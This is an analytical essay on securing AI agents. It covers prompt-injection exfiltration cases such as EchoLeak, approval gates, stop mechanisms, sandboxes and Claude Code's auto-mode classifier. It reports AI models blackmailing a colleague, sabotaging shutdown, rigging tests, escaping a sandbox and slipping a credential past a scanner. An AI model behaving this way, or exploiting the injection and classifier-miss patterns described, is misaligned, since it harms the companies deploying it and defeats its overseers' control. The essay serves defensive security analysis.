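An office agent that can't read anything confidential isn't much use. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposes a narrower restriction in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content and get the agent to send out the private data.

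The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow that instruction.

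Developers can label outside text as data, or train models to prioritize the user's instructions. Both make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it may never be fully preventable. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Willison is also unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording the message, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 14 emails succeeded would be better than even.

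### How data left Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The security firm Aim Security found it and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before it became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider can use an email to extract confidential data through Copilot without the recipient clicking on anything. The outsider sends an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it writes confidential details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's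 software then tries to load the image, and the request carries the details to the outsider's server.

Removing any one of Willison's three ingredients would have stopped this attack. If Copilot had kept outsiders' emails separate from the other material it read, the instructions would never have reached it. If it had been unable to read confidential files, it would have had nothing worth stealing to put in the image address. If its answers could not have triggered a request to an outside server, the details would have stayed on the employee's screen.

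The outgoing channel was also the hardest of the three to spot. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so anyone checking its list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to communicate. The leak went through the software that displayed its answers. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which that software could load images, but one of the approved Microsoft services would forward requests to other sites.

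*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. It also describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. In that case, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025.

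Willison generally recommends removing the outgoing channel, because an agent usually loses less of its usefulness that way. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does this. Browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds that hidden instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

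It is hard to be sure that every channel through which data could leave is closed. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened those messages, images in them could carry data out. In July he described a flaw in Claude's browsing tool, which could open only addresses from a few permitted sources. These included links on pages it had already visited, and a researcher learned a user's name from the sequence of links that Claude followed. Anthropic has since removed such links from the permitted sources. Willison's rule is logically sound, but a deployer can rely on it only if they have correctly identified every way the agent can communicate.

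### Better resistance to injection

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results that challenge pessimism about prompt injection. In auto mode, a classifier checks the coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even without this safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with OpenAI's comparable safeguard and 19.03% with full access.

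These numbers are impressive, but they come from a fixed set of attacks tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker would tune against the model in use. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Rehberger claimed worked 80% of the time. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Injection has probably become much harder against some models, which lowers the rate of harmful attempts, but that doesn't yet justify giving an agent data whose loss the deployer couldn't bear.

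### What Willison's rule misses

The rule concerns data theft, but a company can also lose money without leaking any secrets, for example if the invoice agent obeys a line in a supplier's bill and pays a false account. David C passes on a stricter principle, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An invoice agent reading a supplier's email would then have only the supplier's privileges, which don't include paying bills from the company's account.

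Willison's rule is also meant to stop attackers, but an agent that misbehaves unprompted needs no untrusted content. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, Alex found both a motive and leverage in the company's own correspondence, so filtering out messages from strangers would not have helped. Neither would blocking communication with the outside world, because Alex threatened Kyle, a colleague. Removing any one of the three elements would have stopped EchoLeak, but only removing access to private data would also have stopped Alex.

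### Misaligned models as insiders

Governments already use the term "insider risk" for harm done by someone with legitimate access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should apply the concept to AI models. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Official US definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so Pistillo and colleagues can apply the term to a model without deciding whether it has intentions.

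A June 2026 memo by Pistillo and colleagues begins by documenting how much access AI models now have. The Department of War runs them on classified networks. Its platform GenAI.mil has reached more than 1.3 million users, and the agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The memo then lists behaviour from laboratory tests, including blackmail, sabotage and covert attempts to gain further privileges. Pistillo and colleagues concede that models which do this in adversarial tests won't necessarily do it in deployment, but they still call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. Most insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person, so a model with an analyst's access can fall outside them.

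The comparison with human insiders works well for the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but less well for prevention. Investigators vetting a person can look into debts, foreign contacts and previous jobs, and someone who was reliable last year will probably be reliable this year. A model has no comparable life history. A deployer can instead put it through thousands of simulated temptations, which no employer could do with a recruit, but the model may recognise the tests, and the results may no longer apply after an update. A vetting error also affects every copy of the model, whereas the memo's example of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave secrets to a hostile state, involved one person.

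Deterrence is even weaker. A clerk tempted to sell files has to consider prison and the loss of a career, but it's unclear what would deter a model in the same way. In the 2026 replication of the blackmail tests, the prospect of review restrained GPT-4.1 somewhat but hardly restrained DeepSeek V3.2.

AI agents differ from human insiders most in motive. A person's grievances and money troubles tend to build up over months, which gives colleagues a chance to notice. An agent can acquire a motive from a single email, as Alex did when it learned it would be replaced. An investigator who examined Alex the day before would probably have found nothing.

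"Functionally indistinguishable" is therefore too strong, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also caution that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents. Pistillo and colleagues draw a moderate conclusion from their analogy. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, adding controls for whatever testing and monitoring miss, and defining which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. The differences between models and people suggest a stricter approach. Security services vet and deter their staff, but they also restrict each person to the secrets the job requires. If vetting and deterrence work poorly on models, security depends more on restricting access. Restrictions are also easier to enforce on an agent, because it doesn't overhear colleagues' conversations.

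### The cost of withholding access

The main objection is that much of an agent's value comes from the access this policy would deny it. Willison himself calls access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place". An invoice agent without access to a mailbox or bank account could only answer questions about accounting. The news site The Record reports that one proposed defence, which David C had highlighted, would by its creator's own admission "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and its chief information security officer, whom Willison quotes, acknowledged that using the mode means losing some functionality.

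Withholding access from agents doesn't eliminate the risk. A person then has to pay the bills, and people also misread decimal points and fall for false account numbers. For an ordinary office task, the fair comparison is between the expected loss from using an agent and the expected loss from using a clerk plus the clerk's salary. Deployers can also choose something in between, such as giving the agent narrower permissions or requiring a person to approve each payment.

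The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners respond that access can grow in stages. The six agencies recommend starting with a small set of permitted actions, widening access and autonomy as evaluations support it, and rolling both back after failures. The invoice agent might begin by drafting payments for a clerk to release. After some months, the company could let it pay small bills from established suppliers, then larger ones.

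This is a good answer for ordinary mistakes. An agent that has read 10,000 bills correctly will probably read the next 100 correctly too, provided they look similar. It is a weaker answer for manipulation, because criminals have little reason to attack an agent that can only write drafts, and the attacks may start when it gains the right to pay. It is weaker still for misalignment, because an agent that behaves well under close supervision, with little power, may never have faced the kind of situation that made Alex misbehave. Evidence from one model is also a poor guide to how its replacement will behave.

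A company that adds permissions every quarter could also slowly end up with an overpowered agent. The company in the procurement example ended up with one partly because it never reviewed its original decision. The agencies want continuous evaluation to decide each expansion, but they don't specify how much good performance is enough to justify the next permission. For payments of a few hundred dollars, a deployer can find out by trying. If a single action could bankrupt the company or flood a valley, no practical trial would be long enough, and that permission should stay with people or conventional controls.

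## The case for broad access with human approval of consequential actions

If the company withholds the right to pay, it loses most of the invoice agent's usefulness, although very little of the agent's work is dangerous. The agent can read a bill, match it to an order, ask the supplier about a missing reference and fill in the payment form without moving any money. Money moves only when the payment is released, so the company could let the agent do everything up to that point and put an approval gate there, where a clerk releases or refuses the payment.

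Nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless or easy to correct, but a few can't be undone. If a person has to approve those few, the company still saves most of the labour, and somebody has decided on every serious action and can explain why. Like a payment cap, the approval requirement applies whatever the cause of a bad payment, though the approver may not notice that anything is wrong.

### Anthropic's three recommendations

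In its 2025 study, Anthropic stressed that the probability of such harm was still very low. It nonetheless advised deployers to require human oversight and approval of any action with irreversible consequences, to compare the information a model can access with what the people it deals with need to know, and to be careful about strongly instructing a model to pursue a particular goal.

The advice about information differs from least privilege, which depends on what the agent's task requires. The invoice agent may well need every supplier's price list to check the bills, but no supplier needs to know another supplier's prices. The company could run a separate session for each supplier and load only that supplier's file. An email to the wrong person would be much less likely to contain a competitor's prices, because the agent writing it did not have them.

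The wording of a goal can affect what an agent does. An agent told to "keep the number of overdue bills at zero" has a reason to pay bills that are still in dispute, so it is safer to tell it to "prepare undisputed bills for payment and list the others". Anthropic found that removing language that gave the model a strong goal reduced misbehaviour somewhat. This can't prevent all misbehaviour, since several models blackmailed Kyle without any assigned goal. Careful wording and limits on the information an agent sees should reduce harmful attempts, but human approval is still needed to catch the rest.

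### Choosing which actions need approval

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misjudges a payment is also likely to misjudge whether to ask about it. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that should require human approval are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

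For an office agent, it also helps to ask whether the effect leaves the organisation. A company can restore its own records from a backup, but it can't remove an email from a supplier's inbox or take money back out of another bank. Suppose that the invoice agent's 400 daily actions divide up like this (the figures are again invented):

| Action | Number per day | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | Does the effect leave the company? |
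|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and filing messages | 200 | Yes | Small | No |
| Updating internal records | 50 | Yes, from a backup | Moderate | No |
| Emailing suppliers | 100 | No | Usually small | Yes |
| Paying accounts it has paid before | 40 | Often, if the supplier cooperates | Up to the whole payment | Yes |
| Paying new or changed accounts | 10 | Rarely, if the account is false | Up to the whole payment | Yes |

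If a clerk needs 30 seconds to check an action, approving all 400 takes 200 minutes a day. Over 260 working days that is about 867 hours, or nearly half of a full-time job. Approving only the ten payments to new or changed accounts takes five minutes a day. The clerk could instead spend two minutes on each of the ten, long enough to find the account number on an old contract, and finish in 20 minutes. Checking all 400 actions as carefully would take more than 13 hours.

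The second scheme uses the account to decide when approval is needed because a criminal usually has to get the money sent to a new account. A mistaken payment to a regular supplier is less serious, since the supplier wants to keep the customer and will probably return the money or credit it to the next bill.

But the scheme still lets the agent do many harmful things without approval. If the agent reads $1,850 as $185,000 and pays a regular supplier, nobody reviews the payment first, and the company may struggle to get the money back if that supplier is about to go bankrupt. The agent can also pay disputed bills, accept padded bills from an established supplier, or email one supplier another's prices. If it can edit supplier records, it can enter a false account number, and a later payment to that account may look like one to a known account. The approval check therefore has to compare each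 payment with a list that the agent can't change.

The company could also require approval for payments over $10,000 and for emails that carry attachments or go to new addresses. If that adds three payments and eight emails a day, the clerk has 21 items to review, which takes ten and a half minutes. This catches the $185,000 mistake. It doesn't catch a confidential price typed into a routine reply, because that would require reading all 100 emails, which takes 50 minutes. It also misses a large payment split into several of $9,900, unless the rule counts the day's total. The company has to decide which of the remaining losses to accept.

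### What the approver sees, and who approves

The clerk should see the payee, the amount and the account number exactly as the software will send them to the bank, next to the original bill and the account number used last time. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute, because an agent that has misread the bill will repeat its mistake, and a deceptive one will write whatever is likely to win approval. The approval should cover only the payment on the screen, so that changing even one digit afterwards requires a new approval.

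The person who approves an action should already have the right to take it without the agent. Otherwise people can use the agent to get around the company's rules, as the malicious employee did by having an update agent delete the firewall logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. That would help against the employee, but less at SPEBank, where the chief executive wanted the messages deleted and would have approved the deletion himself. A company can require someone other than the requester to approve actions that destroy evidence or benefit the requester.

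*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a similar gate with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 on a different problem, in which agents damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. The gate blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence it could check in its workspace or a user confirmed the request a second time. All seven measures of the problem fell, by 41% to 72%. A written rule that demanded the same kind of evidence, without a gate, reduced them by 55% to 69%, so much of the gate's benefit may come from making the agent check again. A second confirmation also does little to help if it comes from the person who made the false accusation.

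The deployer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. For payments, the safest rule is to treat no answer as a refusal. The agencies similarly recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default. If the clerk hasn't answered after, say, four hours, the request could go to the clerk's deputy while the agent works on other bills. The deployer would occasionally pay a late fee. In Anthropic's emergency-alert scenario, the same rule would have saved Kyle's life, because the unapproved cancellation would not have taken effect. Waiting is a bad default only where delay itself causes harm, as it can when a tank is filling up in a plant.

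### Stopping a running agent

Approval gates only cover actions that somebody thought of in advance. For everything else, the deployer needs to be able to stop the agent while it is working, and asking it to stop is unreliable. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents check the health of a server and sent them an order to halt partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the order when it appeared in command output and always acknowledged it when it appeared in the conversation, but they didn't stop in any of the 40 runs. They tended to finish the remaining checks and write their report before mentioning the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the order in command output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

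Munirathinam then tested six models on a simulated task. When the order was only a request, the agents obeyed it in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. In another 120 runs, the software around the model scanned each tool result for the order and ended the run when it found one, before the model could act again. This worked every time, but Munirathinam acknowledges that it had to, because the stop didn't depend on the model. The test mainly shows that the software could handle the six models' different ways of calling tools. The study is small and several of its models are old, but the case for a stop outside the model doesn't depend on the exact rate at which models obey.

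Software like this can stop only an agent that runs inside it. A deployer can also shut down the agent's process, cut its network connection or revoke its credentials. For the invoice agent, revoking the bank credential is probably the most dependable option, since the bank will then refuse new payments even if another copy of the agent is still running. The agent must have no control over the mechanism that stops it. Munirathinam cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

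### Giving the agent someone to ask

A gate or a stop command takes effect after an agent has chosen what to do. Supervision might also change what the agent chooses, if it can bring a problem to a person before acting. The emails in the blackmail scenario made honest means look hopeless, and a channel to an independent reviewer would give an agent in that position another honest option.

The evidence for this comes from tests of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job, for example by rigging the tests that check its code. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gomez with eight models. Without any safeguard, the models cheated 23.6% of the time. A structured way to report problems reduced that to 15.0%, a written policy against cheating to 9.7%, and the two together to 5.3%. With both in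 place, six of the eight models never cheated, and no agent that reported a problem also cheated. When agents reported a defect, they diagnosed it correctly 99.4% of the time. Gomez found no detectable loss of completed work or increase in cost.

The policy did more than the reporting channel when each was used alone, so the channel looks most useful as an addition to clear rules. The results for asking a person were better on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. On its larger tasks, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, instructions to stop and report the contradiction reduced this only to 54%, but letting the agent request human intervention reduced it to 9%.

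Agents were substantially safer when their prompts told them they could quit, according to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes simulated scenarios with and without that permission. Munirathinam describes the loss of helpfulness as negligible.

These results are more encouraging than those of the 2026 blackmail replication, possibly because the reporting channel offered help with a task the agent couldn't finish honestly, while the compliance team mentioned in the replication served only as a warning. An agent loses little by reporting that a programming task is impossible, but one trying to avoid replacement has less reason to consult a reviewer who may confirm the replacement. The programming results are therefore good evidence that a reporting channel reduces cheating on blocked tasks, but only weak evidence that it would prevent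 blackmail.

A company that opens such a channel also has to staff it. If the invoice agent asked for help with 2% of its actions, staff would have eight questions a day to answer, and some would take much longer than 30 seconds.

### Human oversight in EU law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The rule also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. How much oversight a system needs depends on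 its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, or even each irreversible one. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, a power to override may still require approval beforehand in practice, because some actions, such as a completed payment, can't be overridden afterwards.

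The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A clerk who isn't allowed to refuse a payment that the finance director wants would presumably lack that authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. Those built into products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the European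 Commission limit the oversight requirements for some of those products where other safety rules give equal or better protection. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities.

A new agent that ranks job applicants would probably have to comply from December 2027. The invoice agent, which only pays suppliers, probably falls into neither group, so the company would still decide whether to use approval gates for it.

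## The case for unattended work inside technical limits

An approval gate suits the invoice agent because the agent takes few risky actions and software can identify them by amount, account number or recipient. A coding agent is harder to supervise this way because it does much of its work by running commands, and a command can list the files in a folder, install a program or wipe a disk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic and some makers of personal assistants now prefer to let the agent do most of its work alone while software limits what it can do.

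Part of their case is that users rarely reject permission prompts and often turn them off. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts. About 62% have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. Without an automatic check, those users would realistically have no check. Constant approval also removes much of the reason for having an agent because, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, a user who has to keep answering requests can't start a large task and walk away.

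Technical limits also let people make fewer decisions about an agent's actions and give each one more thought. A deployer can spend an afternoon deciding which folders, websites and accounts the agent needs, whereas a user who gets a hundred approval prompts a day hurries through them. Fatigue doesn't weaken technical limits as it does human review. In Anthropic's tests, its automatic check blocked the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on.

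### Sandboxes, permitted destinations and hidden credentials

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. An operating system can enforce these limits, and so can a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files and programs. If the invoice agent runs in a sandbox that contains only this month's bills, it can't open the payroll files, whatever its reason for trying. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic contrasted supervising what an agent does with restricting what it can do, and said its engineers had put the most effort into restriction.

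A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. The invoice agent could still delete every bill it was working on, or misuse any connection that the deployer left open. The sandbox can also have flaws, and Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in this part of its defences. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Forkast reports that companies' compliance teams complain that their security software can't see what happens inside the sandbox.

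Most office agents need some network access, so deployers often give the sandbox a list of permitted destinations and block all others. This stops an agent from sending files to a stranger's server, but not from doing harm through a permitted destination. The invoice agent's list has to include the bank, so the agent can still pay a false account. An approved service may also forward requests elsewhere, which is how data left in EchoLeak.

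Deployers can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. When an agent requests a payment, for example, a separate program outside the sandbox can add the secret key and pass the request to the bank. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the cause. NVIDIA argues against relying on the software around the model for this guarantee, because developers design that software to be easy to modify, so it can't reliably protect its own rules.

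Hiding the key prevents theft but not misuse. An agent that has never seen the key can still request a payment of $185,000, and the outside program will add the key unless it enforces a cap of its own. Hiding the key still matters, because a stolen key can be used from anywhere until someone revokes it, while an agent without the key can do damage only through that one program, which the deployer can switch off.

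### How auto mode decides

None of these limits can distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the user didn't if both files are in the same folder. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to make that distinction. It uses a second model, a classifier, to block actions that look dangerous unless the user has authorised them.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of. In one internal case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of development in a code project. Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job" and Claude tried to delete the job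 with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The classifier would block the same commands if an attacker or a misaligned model had produced them.

Claude can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without going through the classifier. Edits are exempt because version control stores earlier versions of the code, so the user can review and reverse any changes. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless the user has a narrow standing rule that allows them. Auto mode suspends standing rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.

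The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model reconsiders, this time reasoning in writing. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive excuse. It also doesn't see what the tools returned, which keeps most hidden instructions from reaching it. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

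More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (by turning off logging, for example), running untrusted code, and skipping review on shared systems. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current project as trusted. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to tidy up doesn't authorise a mass deletion.

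When the classifier blocks an action, Claude learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, or the run ends if there is no user to ask. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

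Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start every interactive terminal session in auto mode, whatever the plan, unless a setting changes this. Users can still choose a mode with almost no checks, but Anthropic recommends that mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

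### What a miss rate means over many actions

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It mistakenly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls, and it missed 17% of the overeager actions and 5.7% of the attempted leaks. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

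In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated a vague request, or the user's earlier approval of something similar, as permission for an action the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later tests produced very different rates. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, against 13.6% for paid human testers. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in an outside stress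 test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because many of the actions never reached the classifier.

A miss rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the tests used to measure it, and nobody can say which of these rates would apply to an office. The table shows what each would mean for the invoice agent, which takes 104,000 actions a year, 10.4 of them harmful attempts. The last column assumes that the attempts occur independently and at random.

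| Test set | Share missed | Harmful actions per year that succeed | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% | 8.4 | almost certain |
| Real overeager actions | 17% | 1.8 | 83% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 1.1 | 68% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks | 7% | 0.7 | 52% |
| Artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.6 | 45% |

Even at the best rate, a company with one agent has nearly an even chance of a harmful action each year. With 100 such agents, it would have about 60 harmful actions a year, or 177 at the 17% miss rate. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much damage each action can do. At the 17% miss rate, the expected loss for one agent is about $88,000 a year if each harmful action costs $50,000, and $177 if a cap limits the cost of each to $100.

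The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic accepts the 17% miss rate. If the classifier stopped after its first, more cautious verdict, it would miss only 6.6% of overeager actions but would wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary ones. The invoice agent would then face about 8,840 false alarms a year instead of 416. Adding the second check lets through roughly one more harmful action a year but prevents some 8,400 interruptions. That trade is reasonable if the extra action misfiles a bill, but not if it empties the account.

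Retries make the figures worse. Suppose that a blocked agent tries another harmful route instead of a safe one, and that each try has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is then 43%. Handing control back to a person after three consecutive blocks keeps that chance from rising further with more tries.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode only weakly, because a model did the grading and because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also reports that people who adopted auto mode at work submit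 about 25% more code changes, but keen users may have adopted it first.

Anthropic concludes from its own numbers that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who was reading every prompt carefully.

### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several of them, just as a $10,000 approval threshold misses a large payment split into several of $9,900. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this problem in a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given its staff limited access to the model, which often kept looking for a way around a restriction where earlier models had given up. In one evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in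 its sandbox and then published them on a public website. In another, a scanner stopped it from using a credential, so it got the credential past the scanner in steps that might each have looked acceptable.

OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and trained this model to remember them for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. People therefore make far fewer decisions, and each comes with a specific reason to look closely.

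Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It gave no miss rate. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user without a good reason and tried but failed to reach some belonging to colleagues. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. Low severity seems a generous rating for that command. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored limited internal access.

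A monitor like this can stop a slow escalation if the early steps do little damage on their own. It's less useful when the first step is the harmful one, such as a single payment to a false account, because the money is gone before there is a sequence to read. It also complements a classifier like Anthropic's. A model that hides its intentions can still trigger a rule about actions, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may catch a plan whose individual actions all look innocent.

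### Backups and spending limits

When the other layers fail, a backup can keep the damage small. Anthropic relies on version control when it lets Claude edit project files without a check, but version control can restore only what the user has saved to it. If a command might discard unsaved changes, the classifier now first receives the project's current state, which shows what the user would lose.

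Backups help only if the agent has no permission to delete or overwrite them and someone notices the damage before the last good copy expires. They can't bring back anything that has already left the company. For money, the nearest equivalent to a backup is a hard spending limit. Willison (2026) recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that are separate from the live business and have strict spending limits, so that a thief who gets them can do little damage.

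### Meta's Muse

A personal assistant needs most of these layers at once. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It reads its user's email, books travel, shops and negotiates, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In an earlier post on agent security, Meta named three capabilities much like those in Willison's rule, except that the third covers any tool the agent calls on its own. Muse has all three, so its safety depends on the layers around it.

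According to Meta (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A separate agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is isolated from Muse, and it must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse can use passwords and payment cards without seeing them, and it makes some purchases with a single-use card number. It asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and it shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do. That record mainly helps afterwards, although a user who reads the planned steps might stop one before Muse takes it.

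Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the action. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people start approving by reflex when they have to approve every small thing, so Muse asks for approval of sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

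Muse is therefore a compromise between approval and unattended work, but users can misunderstand what they have approved. In September, the technology reviewer Matt Robb found that Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. Mint reports that he later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, and had assumed that it would still ask about offers. Meta said that Muse hadn't breached any privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt.

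None of the technical layers could have helped Robb, because the permission he had given covered the sale. He had agreed to more than he understood. Auto mode's classifier makes a similar error when it treats a vague request as consent to a specific action. Meta did not publish an error rate for Sentinel in its announcement, so nobody can compare the two products' safety numerically.

### Developers' ratings of their own models

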